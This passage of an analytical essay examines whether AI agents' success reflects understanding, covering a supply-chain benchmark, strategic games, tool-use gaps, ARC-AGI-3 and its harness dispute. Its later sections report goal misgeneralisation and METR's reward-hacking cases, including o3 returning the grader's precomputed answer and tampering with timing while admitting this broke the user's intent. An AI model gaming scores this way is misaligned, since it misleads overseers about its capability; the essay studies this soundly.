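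The detection figures support this less than they seem to, because they don't count false alarms. A model that named all six factors as problems every week would detect every real problem immediately. DeepSeek and Grok named real problems fastest, but they may also have seen problems in calm weeks and paid to avoid them, which would mean they misread the situation. Counting how often each model named a problem that didn't exist would show whether this happened.

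### Doing too little and doing too much

The run in which Claude scored 0.26 also contains the clearest case of under-reaction. In week 16 Claude noticed that the port was becoming congested and skipped its sea order. The congestion lasted from week 17 to week 24, while demand rose. By week 22 the company had been out of stock for two weeks. Claude observed that 104 units were in transit, called them four to five weeks of cover, and ordered nothing, although most of those units were held up by the congestion it had diagnosed. The company was out of stock for four weeks in a row, which cost it $660 to $823 a week. The stronger reference policy kept placing modest orders, which arrived as the port cleared.

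A sea order placed in week 22 could not have arrived before week 25, so earlier decisions had already emptied the shelves. Only air freight could still help, and it cost $15 a unit, compared with $20 for each lost sale.

DeepSeek over-reacted to a canal closure that lasted only two weeks. It correctly identified the closure in its first week. Within two weeks it had locked in freight rates for a month, flown in units and ordered 80 more, although it already had 117 on the way and was selling about 20 a week. The canal reopened, but the company still had to pay for everything DeepSeek had bought, and the run ended with a skill of −1.45.

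The same model can err in both directions. In the nine runs where Claude did worse than the simple rule, it spent more on air freight than the difference in cost between the two. About nine in ten of those air orders coincided with a real disruption, so Claude was mostly overpaying to deal with real problems.

In 63% of the runs with defective batches, GPT-5.4 mentioned the defects but never ordered an inspection, which Deb and Krishnan also count as under-reaction. At the benchmark's prices, that was often the right choice. Even at the highest defect rate, 6%, a batch of 20 contains 1.2 bad units on average. An inspection recovers about 70% of them, or 0.84 units, and saves at most $35 on each ($15 for rework and $20 for a lost sale). It therefore saves at most about $29 but costs $40, and it can pay for itself only in batches of about 27 units or more. A model that mentions a problem without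 acting on it may have calculated or guessed that the remedy costs too much.

The benchmark's "knowing-doing rate" is the share of correctly diagnosed problem weeks in which the company still ran out of stock. The rate was 34–43% for all four models when congestion was prolonged. It is a poor measure of the gap between knowing and doing because severe problems are both easier to notice and more likely to cause shortages. With every model, the company ran out more often in the problem weeks the model diagnosed than in those it missed. A fairer measure would also report how often the company ran out in the same weeks under the stronger reference policy.

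The rate also doesn't capture over-reaction. An agent that flew in 20 units every week, at a cost of $300 a week, would seldom run out and so would appear to act on everything it knew. GPT-5.4 had the highest skill and DeepSeek the lowest, yet they ran out equally often in the weeks they diagnosed. Deb and Krishnan acknowledge both problems and don't use the rate to rank the models.

A more basic difficulty is that an agent gets credit for knowing about a problem just by naming it. Claude named the port as a problem but then treated units stuck outside it as if they would soon be on the shelf, so it hadn't grasped what the congestion meant for the next few weeks. The stronger reference policy also uses the true odds, such as the 85% chance that congestion continues from one week to the next, while the models received only a description in words. Part of their shortfall may therefore come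 from not knowing how long problems usually last, rather than from failing to use what they know.

### Beliefs about an opponent

Games with simple payoffs make it much clearer what a belief implies. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, had language models play a game in which each of two players repeatedly chooses A or B. The model knows all the payoffs and sees every past move. It doesn't know how often its opponent tends to play A, though that tendency never changes. If the opponent plays A with probability q, the expected payoff of an action is

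expected payoff = q × (payoff if the opponent plays A) + (1 − q) × (payoff if the opponent plays B)

Suppose that choosing A yields 6 if the opponent chooses A and 2 if the opponent chooses B, while choosing B yields 3 against A and 5 against B. If q, the probability that the opponent chooses A, is 0.3, the expected payoff is 3.2 for A and 4.4 for B, so a player who believes that q is 0.3 should choose B.

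Sobotka and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. They trained probes to read an estimate of q from each model's activations just before it chose. In about 95% of games, a player who made the best choice given that estimate would have earned more than the model did. Llama's play closed only 34% of the gap between random and perfect play. Acting on the probe's estimate would have closed 96% of the remaining gap.

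The 95% figure counts small gains as well as large ones. A model that picks the better action nine times out of ten still earns slightly less than one that always picks it. But the result held when the researchers looked only at each model's most likely action, and Llama's shortfall was large.

Another objection is that the probe's estimate may not be a belief of the model's. The best simple guess at q is how often the opponent has played A so far, and a probe trained on the list of past moves did almost as well as one trained on the activations, so the models may have stored the moves without drawing any conclusion from them. This objection doesn't apply to the estimates the models gave in words when asked. Those were less accurate, but acting on them would also have earned more than the models' own play.

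Sobotka and colleagues then tried to strengthen the link between belief and action. Changing the activations to represent a different opponent moved the model's choices in the expected direction in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. Writing the probe's estimate into the prompt changed the choices much more, but it didn't reliably raise the payoffs. So even when given a good estimate of q, the models often failed to choose the action it favoured.

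Part of the reason was a preference for the action labeled A, which had nothing to do with the opponent. The models often gave A a probability above 90% when it was the better action, but gave B a much lower and more variable probability when B was better. The preference followed the letter rather than the order in which the prompt listed the actions. Stating the estimate in the prompt weakened this preference but did not remove it.

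The prompt also told the models to reply with a single letter, so they could not write out the calculation. A person who had to answer immediately might also do badly. For GPT-5.4 mini, a more recent model, the gap mostly closed in games with two actions but reappeared in games with three.

The models also sometimes played well without an identifiable belief about the opponent's type. In one version, the opponent was one of two types that differed in their own payoffs, and the probes could barely decode which type it was from the activations. The larger models still chose the best action more often than in versions where the type was easier to decode. They may have responded directly to the opponent's past moves without working out its type.

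### Knowing when to use a tool

Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, scored knowing and acting separately for a decision that most agents face constantly, which is whether to use a tool. A model needs a tool to find out today's weather in Paris, but not to name the capital of France. The researchers built 1,076 tasks, some of which need tools throughout, some only in part and some not at all. In one test, a model had to say which tools a task required without carrying it out. In another, it did the task and could use whatever tools it liked. They scored both by comparing the model's set of tools, X, with the correct set, T:

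score = number of tools in both X and T ÷ number of tools in either

If a task needs no tools, a model scores 1 for choosing none and 0 for choosing any.

Several of the 18 models came in two forms, with and without extended reasoning. The table shows how often two of these models identified the right tools and then used the wrong ones.

| Model | Tasks that need tools throughout | Tasks that need no tools |
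|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, without reasoning | 44% | 2% |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 4% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, without reasoning | 10% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 6% | 42% |

Reasoning nearly closed Qwen's gap between judgment and action on tasks that needed tools, but it widened the gap for both models on tasks that didn't. On those tasks, both models more often judged correctly that they needed no tool, but they also used tools more often. With reasoning, the share of these tasks that Claude judged correctly rose from 29% to 45%, while the share in which it used no tools fell from 21% to 11%.

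These needless calls may not be mistakes. People can know they don't need a calculator to add 38 and 47, and still use one to be safe. A tool can be useful without being necessary, so the two tests measure different things. The models also usually got the answers right. Qwen3-Max completed 96% of the tasks that needed no tools, although it avoided using tools in only 19% of them. Needless calls waste time and money, which makes them a defect in a product, but they are weak evidence that a model failed to act on a correct belief. Failing to call a tool that the model has just labeled necessary is better evidence, and reasoning greatly reduced that failure in Qwen.

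On tasks that needed tools for only some steps, the newer GPT-5.5 identified the right set of tools 71% of the time but used exactly that set 15% of the time. Caution may also explain some of that difference, because any extra tool call counts as an error.

Such gaps may be less common in other kinds of decisions. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, tested nine models on 2,005 decisions about cancer treatment. In 3–9% of them, a model named the correct next step in its reasoning but gave a different final answer. On 42% of the decisions, no model gave the correct answer, so the gap accounts for only a small part of the errors.

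### Good actions with wrong explanations

An agent can also act well while being wrong about why its actions work. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) reports both failures in two kinds of engineering work. In each, a language model looked at measurements, explained what was happening, chose a change, and saw the result.

In one task, the model tried to speed up programs by changing how a compiler, the software that turns code into machine instructions, translated them. Its changes made the programs faster 72% of the time, but its explanation matched the measured effects only 41% of the time. In one case, the model said it was reducing cache misses, which occur when a processor has to fetch data from slower memory. The program ran faster, but the rate of cache misses stayed at about 22.2%.

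In the other task, the model adjusted the settings used to train a neural network. Its explanations matched the measurements 90% of the time, but its changes improved the result only 60% of the time. It once correctly worked out that a new training method had made learning unstable. It then limited the size of each training step, and the network's error on held-out data rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

Chacón Sartori suggests that the difference depends on how much the model can observe. The model can learn little from the processor's measurements about why a program speeds up, so it relies on general advice from its training. That advice is often good even when the model's explanation for it is wrong. Problems in a training run are easy to see and therefore to diagnose, but the model can't learn how to fix them just by seeing them.

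This is plausible, but two tasks can't establish it. The tasks also differed in the number of available settings (12 and 24) and in how much established advice exists for each. Chacón Sartori says the study doesn't show that observability causes the difference. The success rates are also hard to interpret. The program in the cache example became at most 1.3% faster, and if changes that small count as successes, some may be due to luck or ordinary variation in timing. The 41% and 90% measure whether certain numbers moved as predicted, which can happen by coincidence.

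The training example isn't a clear case of failing to act on knowledge either, because the model knew what was wrong but there is no evidence that it knew how to fix it. A mechanic may likewise know that an engine is overheating because the coolant is leaking and still not know how to mend the leak. In the bandit problem, by contrast, the model had just written down which button to press.

### Three explanations of the gap

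The doctor who prescribed only a painkiller might not have known about antibiotics, might have known but not thought of them, or might have acted from habit. A model's failure can have the same explanations. The model may lack the knowledge it needed, even though it said something true. It may have the knowledge, but the knowledge may not be activated when it chooses. Or the knowledge may be activated while something else determines the choice. These explanations correspond to conditions in Queloz and Beckmann's account of understanding, which requires a sound mechanism that the situation activates and that then determines the output.

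Each explanation fits some of the results. Claude's decision in week 22 looks like a lack of knowledge, since it could name the congestion but misjudged when the trapped units would arrive. Qwen's improvement with reasoning looks like knowledge that it had but used only when it could reason first. The bandit result fits the third explanation best. The model had written out its calculation immediately before choosing, so it hardly needed a reminder, yet it still favoured buttons that had already produced a reward. The bias towards the letter A is another example of something irrelevant affecting a choice. Deb and Krishnan also mention work by Cheng and colleagues on tool use, which found that researchers can read both a model's judgement that it needs a tool and its decision to use one from its activations. The directions that encode the two diverge in later layers, which suggests that the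 judgement doesn't fully control the decision.

The games are harder to classify. Putting the estimate of q into the prompt didn't reliably help, which counts against the idea that the models only needed a reminder. They may have been unable to calculate the expected payoffs without writing anything down, or they may have calculated them and still chosen based on the option's letter. Giving a model both expected payoffs would distinguish these explanations, because it would then choose the higher one if it had lacked only the calculation, but would still choose A too often if the problem was in the choice itself.

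Whether an agent understood its task depends on which explanation is right. If Claude didn't realise that the trapped units would arrive late, it misunderstood part of the situation, and calling this a failure to act on its knowledge credits it with knowledge it didn't have. Someone who knows what to do but forgets at the crucial moment does understand the task. Someone who acts from habit usually does too, as a smoker can understand what smoking does to the lungs. But if a system's statements about a task never affected its actions under any conditions, they would be poor evidence that it understood the task, because it might be reciting them like any other familiar text.

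STOCKTAKE would be a good place to test the three explanations, because the hidden events are fixed and a researcher can replay the same week many times. The researcher could stop Claude's run at week 22, ask how many of the 104 units in transit will be on the shelf next week, and then let Claude place its order. In other replays, Claude would first answer an unrelated question of the same length, so the researcher could check whether any pause for thought improves the order.

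| Explanation | Claude's answer about the units | Claude's order after answering |
|---|---|---|
| The knowledge is absent | Wrong | Still poor |
| The knowledge is present but not called on | Right | Better than after the unrelated question |
| The knowledge doesn't determine the choice | Right | Still poor |

If the answer is wrong, the researcher can give Claude the correct one and let it order again. If the order improves, the missing fact was the only obstacle. If the order is still poor, Claude may not know what an importer should do when a shelf is empty and a port is blocked. The researcher can ask about that next, for instance by having Claude compare the cost of flying in 20 units with the cost of waiting.

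## Winning in an unfamiliar environment without learning how it works

The agents in STOCKTAKE knew their goal, their options and the prices from the start. People who use an unfamiliar machine often have to learn such things by trying something and watching what happens. An agent in that position can succeed by luck, by trying everything, or by acting on a false theory that happens to work. Its success therefore doesn't prove understanding, even though it looks like better evidence than success on a familiar test because the agent appears to have worked out how its surroundings behave.

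### Games without instructions

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small computer games described in its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions don't help, and the games contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures. Later levels combine what the player should have learned in earlier ones. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level.

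The foundation published 25 of the games as a demonstration and kept the rest private so that developers can't train models on them. Official scores for commercial models come from 55 "semi-private" games.

A trial competition in 2025 had shown that a program can win levels without learning much about a game. The winning entry predicted which actions would change the screen and tried those, in the hope of hitting on a solution. It completed 18 levels. ARC-AGI-3 penalises this approach by counting actions. If a is the number of actions an agent takes on a level, and h is a human baseline, roughly the median among people who completed the level, then

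level score = (h ÷ a)²

If people typically need 10 actions and an agent takes 100, it scores 1%. An agent slightly more efficient than people can earn a little over 100%, up to a fixed cap. Level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. Suppose that an agent in a five-level game matches the baseline on level 1, takes twice as many actions as people on level 2, and never finishes level 3. Its score for the game is

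(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25) ÷ (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) = 1.5 ÷ 15 = 10%

The overall score is the average across games. Level 1 gets the smallest weight because the designers made it easy on purpose. A player who acts at random has a 1 in 355 chance of winning level 1 of a game called ls20.

### Three ways of misreading a game

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published in May 2026, examines 160 recorded runs by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% on the semi-private games and Opus 4.7 had scored 0.18%, which was too low to show much about what went wrong. The analysts wrote out a correct strategy for each public game and had AI coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it. They looked for patterns within each model, then across both, and a person checked the findings.

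Most often, a model identified what an action did but not what it was for. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a bucket the right way and dip it in paint to reproduce a picture in the corner. Opus had identified the key that rotated the bucket by step 4 and the one that poured or dipped the paint by step 6. It never inferred that it had to use them together to reproduce the picture, and it scored 0%.

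The models also mistook new games for old ones, including Tetris, Frogger and Sokoban. GPT-5.5 treated ls20 as Breakout, a game about bouncing a ball off a paddle, and wasted actions on controls that would have made sense in that game.

In other runs, a model won a level without learning what it needed for the next one. Opus tended to settle quickly on a theory, often a false one, while GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the right idea and then not act on it. In ar25, where pieces move as mirror images of each other, GPT-5.5 mentioned the mirror effect but kept considering Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

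That comparison isn't entirely like for like, because GPT-5.5 didn't return its reasoning in the ordinary test. The analysts instead ran it in a separate "analysis mode" that encouraged it to describe how it saw the game and what it would try next. Its official score comes from the ordinary test. Asking a model to explain itself may change how it plays, and the reasoning it writes may not be what produced its moves. The analysis also doesn't report how often each pattern occurred.

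Analysts can also read a replay differently. According to the May analysis, Opus 4.7 correctly read the mirrored movement in ar25 by step 4. In June, ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) described Opus 4.7 as completing the same level by brute force in 136 actions without ever stating the rule. The two accounts may concern different runs. Opus 4.8 stated the rule by frame 5 and finished in 24 actions.

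### A level won on a false theory

Opus 4.7's run in ka59 is the clearest case of winning without understanding. The game has two target outlines and two characters that the player can switch between. Opus identified the characters and the targets but wrongly inferred that clicking teleported the active character. It still won level 1 in 37 actions. ARC Prize calls this a coincidence because the level was forgiving enough to be won with a false theory.

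Level 2 required the player to match shapes and push them. Opus's theory became that it should click each target to fill it, and the run never recovered. Opus scored 2.04% for the game.

The win wasn't especially slow. Level 1 makes up at most a fifteenth of the score for a game with five or more levels, so Opus must have earned at least 31% on it, which means it took fewer than twice as many actions as the human baseline. Someone who saw only level 1 would have had little reason to suspect that Opus had misunderstood the click.

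Like the ConceptARC rules that fitted every demonstration, the teleport theory survived because it caused no problems in level 1. Opus reasonably began level 2 with a theory that had just worked, and a person might have done the same. Opus's more serious failure was keeping the theory when level 2 went badly.

### From under 1% to nearly 100%

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model scored 0.50%. Opus 4.8 reached 1.5% in June, and GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8%. On 24 July, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a score of 30.16% for that model. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

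The second harness came out of a dispute in July. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI pointed out that the official harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began deleting the oldest moves. When OpenAI reran the public games with the reasoning kept and long histories summarised, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI also estimated that the average human tester would have scored 48%, so the claim that people can solve every game doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all.

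Chollet replied that a harness is unacceptable if someone made it for the benchmark or built in knowledge of the benchmark's format. He considers general settings fair if they are available to every customer and ARC Prize reports them, even if they differ between providers. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reads this as a concession that the official score had disadvantaged OpenAI. ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. The standard one carries forward only the notes a model saves, while the "Provider Adapter" preserves the model's reasoning and summarises long histories.

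For Astra, the choice of harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% in the standard harness at maximum effort. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that many reports, including The Next Web's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra.

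### Whether the model or the whole system has the capability

Both of Astra's scores are correct, because capability depends on the stated conditions and the scores describe the same model with different kinds of memory. The adapter contains no information about the games, so Astra had observed or worked out for itself whatever it remembered about them. The human testers could also remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier. It therefore seems fair to say that Astra, together with its saved reasoning, learned the games.

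The standard harness also requires a model to decide in advance which of its thoughts to write down. This partly depends on understanding, since someone who understands a game should know better what is worth noting. But if a model fails only when it loses its own reasoning, the failure points to a problem with memory more than an inability to discover rules. The same may be true of some of the spring runs. If the harness also deleted GPT-5.5's reasoning after each move, that could partly explain why it kept reconsidering what kind of game it was playing.

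Other harnesses supply a strategy. *ARC-AGI-3* describes one from Duke University that raised Opus 4.6's score on a version of one game from 0% to 97.1% but left it at 0% on another game. With such a harness, some of the knowledge of how to approach a game may come from its designers.

The format of a game can also hide what a model is able to learn. Gemini 3.1 Pro's official score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.40%. But *DiG-bench* (2026), a set of text games with hidden rules, includes versions of five of the public ARC-AGI-3 games, and the same model completed every level of all five. This is evidence against the claim in *ARC-AGI-3*, based on the Duke result, that models can read the grids well enough. The text versions couldn't reproduce some spatial puzzles exactly, so they may have been easier in other ways as well.

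### Replays of the later models

The reasoning in replays of the stronger models is much more exact. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 translated games into algebraic notation and worked out equations for reflections, which ARC Prize had not seen a model do before.

Astra invented a compact notation to record where objects were, which controls moved them and which steps remained. One plan was to extend one mechanism to length 3, retract another to 2 and then shorten the first to 1. In the adapter, at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. In a separate test where it could run code, Astra wrote programs for a maze game with guards and patrols, including one that checked its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize concludes that once a leading model understands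 a game's mechanics, it generally plays about as efficiently as people.

These examples make it hard to believe that Astra usually wins by accident. However, the account of its replays contains selected, impressive notes and doesn't include how often Astra won a level while holding a false theory, so nobody can yet say whether cases like ka59 have disappeared or only become rare.

The games may also have become more familiar. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 was public and could have trained it on similar puzzles, though there is no evidence that it trained on the private games. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3. In one Witness puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move, so it must have recognised them rather than discovered them by playing.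 In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that this could be an isolated result, since Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. He thinks detailed results from more unfamiliar games are needed to judge how broad the improvement is.

### Agents that write down and test their theories

If agents lose because they hold false theories, making them write down and test those theories should help. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) compares four versions of an agent on the 25 public games. Here, a world model is a description the agent writes and anyone can read, unlike the world models researchers decode from a network's activations.

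One version only had to keep a description of the game in words. A second also had to keep a program that simulated the game and could plan moves. A third was repeatedly told to simplify its program by replacing special cases with general rules. The fourth had to simplify its program too, and had tools that replayed every recorded move in the program and reported any difference from the real screen. All four could write and run code at any time, so the comparison concerns the required world model, not access to a computer.

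The table shows scores as percentages. Rodionov tested GPT-5.6 Sol with a slightly newer version of the system and on only two of the designs.

| Model and reasoning effort | Words only | Program | Program, simplified | Program, simplified and checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
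| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 92.3 | – | – | 99.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 96.0 | – | – | 98.8 |

The version with checks always scored highest, sometimes by less than a point, and used far more computation. A better model or more reasoning usually made a bigger difference. GPT-5.5 did worse when a program was required without checks. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all 183 levels with a description in words alone, using 41% fewer actions than the human baseline.

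The checked version's advantage can't be attributed only to comparing predictions with screens, because that agent also received templates and other tools. Each agent played each game once, and luck mattered. On one game, the checked version scored 4.76% with GPT-5.5 at its higher setting, but between 47% and 100% in the three other settings. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also came out after the public games, so the games may have been in their training data. Rodionov points out that even a program that reproduces every recorded screen may be wrong about a situation the agent hasn't encountered.

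Still, checks of this kind might have helped Opus in ka59. A program based on the teleport theory would have failed the comparison as soon as a click produced a screen it didn't predict.

### Whether efficient success across levels is enough

Winning many levels is much stronger evidence than winning one. If the levels were independent and a false theory had a one-in-three chance of getting an agent through each, it would get the agent through six about once in 729 attempts. The levels aren't independent, since a theory that is nearly right may work on all of them. But each new level can introduce something that a false theory gets wrong, and the action count leaves little room for trial and error.

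This reasoning holds only if the games are new to the player. The foundation has released a program that scores 100% on every public game by repeating moves recorded from human players. Like Block's table of conversations, the program understands nothing, yet it is efficient on every level. Astra's score on the semi-private games is harder to explain this way.

Even in a new game, an agent may learn only the rules it needs to win. *Algebraic World Model* (Pan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with unwinnable levels. In the game sc25, a block moves around a grid and casts spells to reach an exit before its budget runs out. Pan and colleagues altered two levels and set their budgets at 18 and 35, each one unit less than the minimum needed to win. After each attempt, they asked the agent whether the level could be won and why.

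Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both with coding tools, had six runs each. Opus claimed that the level was impossible in three of its runs, and Astra did so in two, but only one of these five claims included the right minimum cost. On one level, Astra found a route that cost 22 and assumed that no route cost less, although a win is possible for 19. These errors don't prove that Astra misunderstood the rules, since a chess player who knows the rules perfectly can miss the quickest checkmate.

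Pan and colleagues' own system used the same Opus 5.5 but made it write its rules as programs, test them against everything it had observed, and prove its conclusions with proof-checking software. It proved all six cases impossible under the rules it had learned, and four of its minimum costs were right. In another run, it proved that the minimum cost of winning was 20. The proof was valid under the rules it had learned, but it hadn't discovered that a block can collect fuel by growing onto it, which made a lower-cost win possible. With a larger budget, the agent could have won by the higher-cost route and nobody would have noticed the missing rule. When the researchers told it that a lower-cost win existed, it went back to the game and found the rule.

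Losing a level doesn't prove that a model misunderstood the game, either. In one game from *DiG-bench*, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed even after the researchers gave it the correct rules.

ARC Prize recommends checking why an agent won a level before treating the win as a sign of understanding. In ka59, a researcher could copy the run at the end of level 1, ask Opus what will happen if it clicks on a free cell, and then make the click. If the teleport theory is correct, the active character should jump to that cell. If it doesn't, the researcher can ask Opus for a new theory and test that too. Using a copy keeps the questions from affecting how Opus plays level 2 in the original run. The researcher can then measure how much more often runs that won level 1 with a correct theory go on to win level 2 than runs that won with a false one.

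## Knowing what was asked and doing something else

Opus 4.7 got stuck in ka59 because it had a false theory of what a click did. An agent can also be right about everything that matters to a task, including what the user wants, and still work towards something else. The user may not be able to tell these two failures apart, because either way they don't get what they asked for. For example, the accounts agent might delete genuine invoices because it thinks they are duplicates, or because its training rewarded it for deleting as many as possible. Working towards something else also differs from the knowing-doing gap, because the agent may pursue its other goal skilfully rather than make a poor attempt at the one it was given.

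### Why understanding a wish isn't a motive to grant it

In 2013 Rob Bensinger, who writes about AI safety, imagined someone who asks a superintelligent machine to fulfil his values and gets a disaster. Bensinger's explanation is that the machine knew what the man meant but had some other goal. A superintelligent machine would be able to understand the request and carry it out, and nobody had built this one to hate him.

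An AI system can know what people want and still pursue something else, and improving its knowledge doesn't automatically change its goal. Similarly, a defendant's lawyer may know exactly what the plaintiff wants, and will use that knowledge to stop her from getting it.

Bensinger argued that developers who want a machine to do what people mean would have to build that goal into an early version of the system, before it understood people well. If they got the goal slightly wrong, a later and cleverer version would recognise the mistake but have no reason to correct it. An online discussion, *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, attributes a similar view to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. In his example, programmers give an AI the goal of making humans happy, and it puts everyone on a dopamine drip. It understands that people object and that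 its programmers now regard the goal as a mistake, but it carries on because they never programmed it to want what they want.

Richard Loosemore, a critic of this argument, replied that an AI confused enough to equate happiness with a drip would be confused about everything else too, and would never become powerful. Yudkowsky's defenders can say that the AI in the story isn't confused, since it knows that people don't want the drip. But Loosemore is partly right about today's agents, which receive their goals in ordinary language. An agent that can understand a long technical manual is unlikely to badly misread a simple request, though understanding the request doesn't guarantee that the agent will act on it.

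Another reply is that Bensinger's argument assumes programmers write down a goal as a formula for the system to maximise. Nobody does this with a language model. Developers train it on text and then reinforce some of its outputs, and only experiments can show what it ends up pursuing. The argument therefore shows only that a system which understands a wish might not act on it, not that it won't. The problem of timing is also less serious, because a language model learns a lot about what people want before developers train it to carry out tasks, and they can use that knowledge in training.

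### The agent that ran past the coin

The best-known experiment in which an agent learned the wrong goal used a much simpler system. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes training an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The training used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour leads to a reward, and the agent was rewarded for reaching the coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so an agent that learned to run to the end got the same reward as one that learned to find coins.

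The researchers then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. They counted this separately from failures of ability, in which the agent died or got stuck before reaching either one. The agent could still get through the new levels, but it did not pursue the goal the researchers had intended. They call this goal misgeneralisation.

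The agent still picked up many coins. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a later version of the experiment in which the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may be only because the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. An agent can easily collect a coin in its path by accident, so the number of coins collected is weak evidence of whether it is trying to collect them.

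More varied training largely fixed the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that when the coin could be anywhere in the last fifth of each training level, the agent learned to get it wherever it was in new levels. The original agent had probably learned the wrong goal because nothing in its training distinguished that goal from the right one.

CoinRun shows that an agent can skillfully pursue the wrong goal, but it isn't an example of knowing what was asked and doing something else. The agent received only rewards and had no other way to learn that the goal was to reach the coin.

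### Models that exploit scoring errors

Language models know far more about what people want from them. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, describes models that appeared to know they were cheating and cheated anyway. METR uses "reward hacking" to mean getting a high score by exploiting errors in the scoring or the set-up, without solving the problem.

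In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to write a program that did a calculation as fast as possible. Its program found the correct answer that the scoring system had already computed for comparison, and returned it. The program also interfered with the timing so that it appeared almost infinitely fast. METR then asked o3 ten times whether its plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time.

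o3's answers weren't automatic, because on some other tasks where it had exploited the scoring, it consistently said that it had done what the user intended. METR suggests that a model may treat a test as a game in which finding an unconventional solution is part of the challenge.

For a different task, METR also added one of four sentences to the prompt and ran o3 20 times with each. Telling o3 to solve the task in the intended way, not to cheat, or not to reward hack made almost no difference, and it still planned to exploit the scoring in most runs. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 planned to exploit the scoring in 14 of 20 runs. METR concedes that o3 could probably tell this scenario was made up. People who did METR's tasks could earn more money by scoring higher, but METR knows of only one who cheated in a similar way.

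These results make misunderstanding an unlikely explanation for o3's behaviour on those tasks. They don't show how often models cheat in general. An earlier version of o3 exploited the scoring in 0.7% of runs on one large set of METR's tasks, but in every run on one task from another set. METR thinks the model may have cheated more on the second set because it could read the scoring program there.

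Some cases remained ambiguous even after METR read them. One task allowed only certain operations, and models often used forbidden ones. METR left this task out of the count because the models might have broken the rule to score higher or just forgotten it. In another task, o3 often wrote code to read an answer key that didn't exist, so it had misjudged the situation and was also trying to cheat.

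If a model can recognise cheating, developers could use one model to detect it and train another to avoid whatever the first detects. Bensinger's argument about timing seemed to rule out this kind of remedy. METR warns that the trained model may instead learn to cheat in ways the first doesn't detect, and suggests that developers use the detected cases to repair the scoring.

### Three time horizons for one model

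A model's measured capability can change greatly depending on whether exploiting an error counts as success. METR measures capability by a model's time horizon, which is how many hours a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) published three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol in June.

| How METR treats cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
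| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | – |

A made-up example shows how the same runs can give such different results. Suppose a model attempts 20 long tasks. It completes six honestly, fails six honestly and successfully cheats on eight. If cheating counts as failure, it completes 6 of 20, or 30%. If the eight cheating runs are excluded, it completes 6 of 12, or 50%. If cheating counts as success, it completes 14 of 20, or 70%. Tasks of this length would be beyond the model's time horizon under the first rule and well within it under the third.

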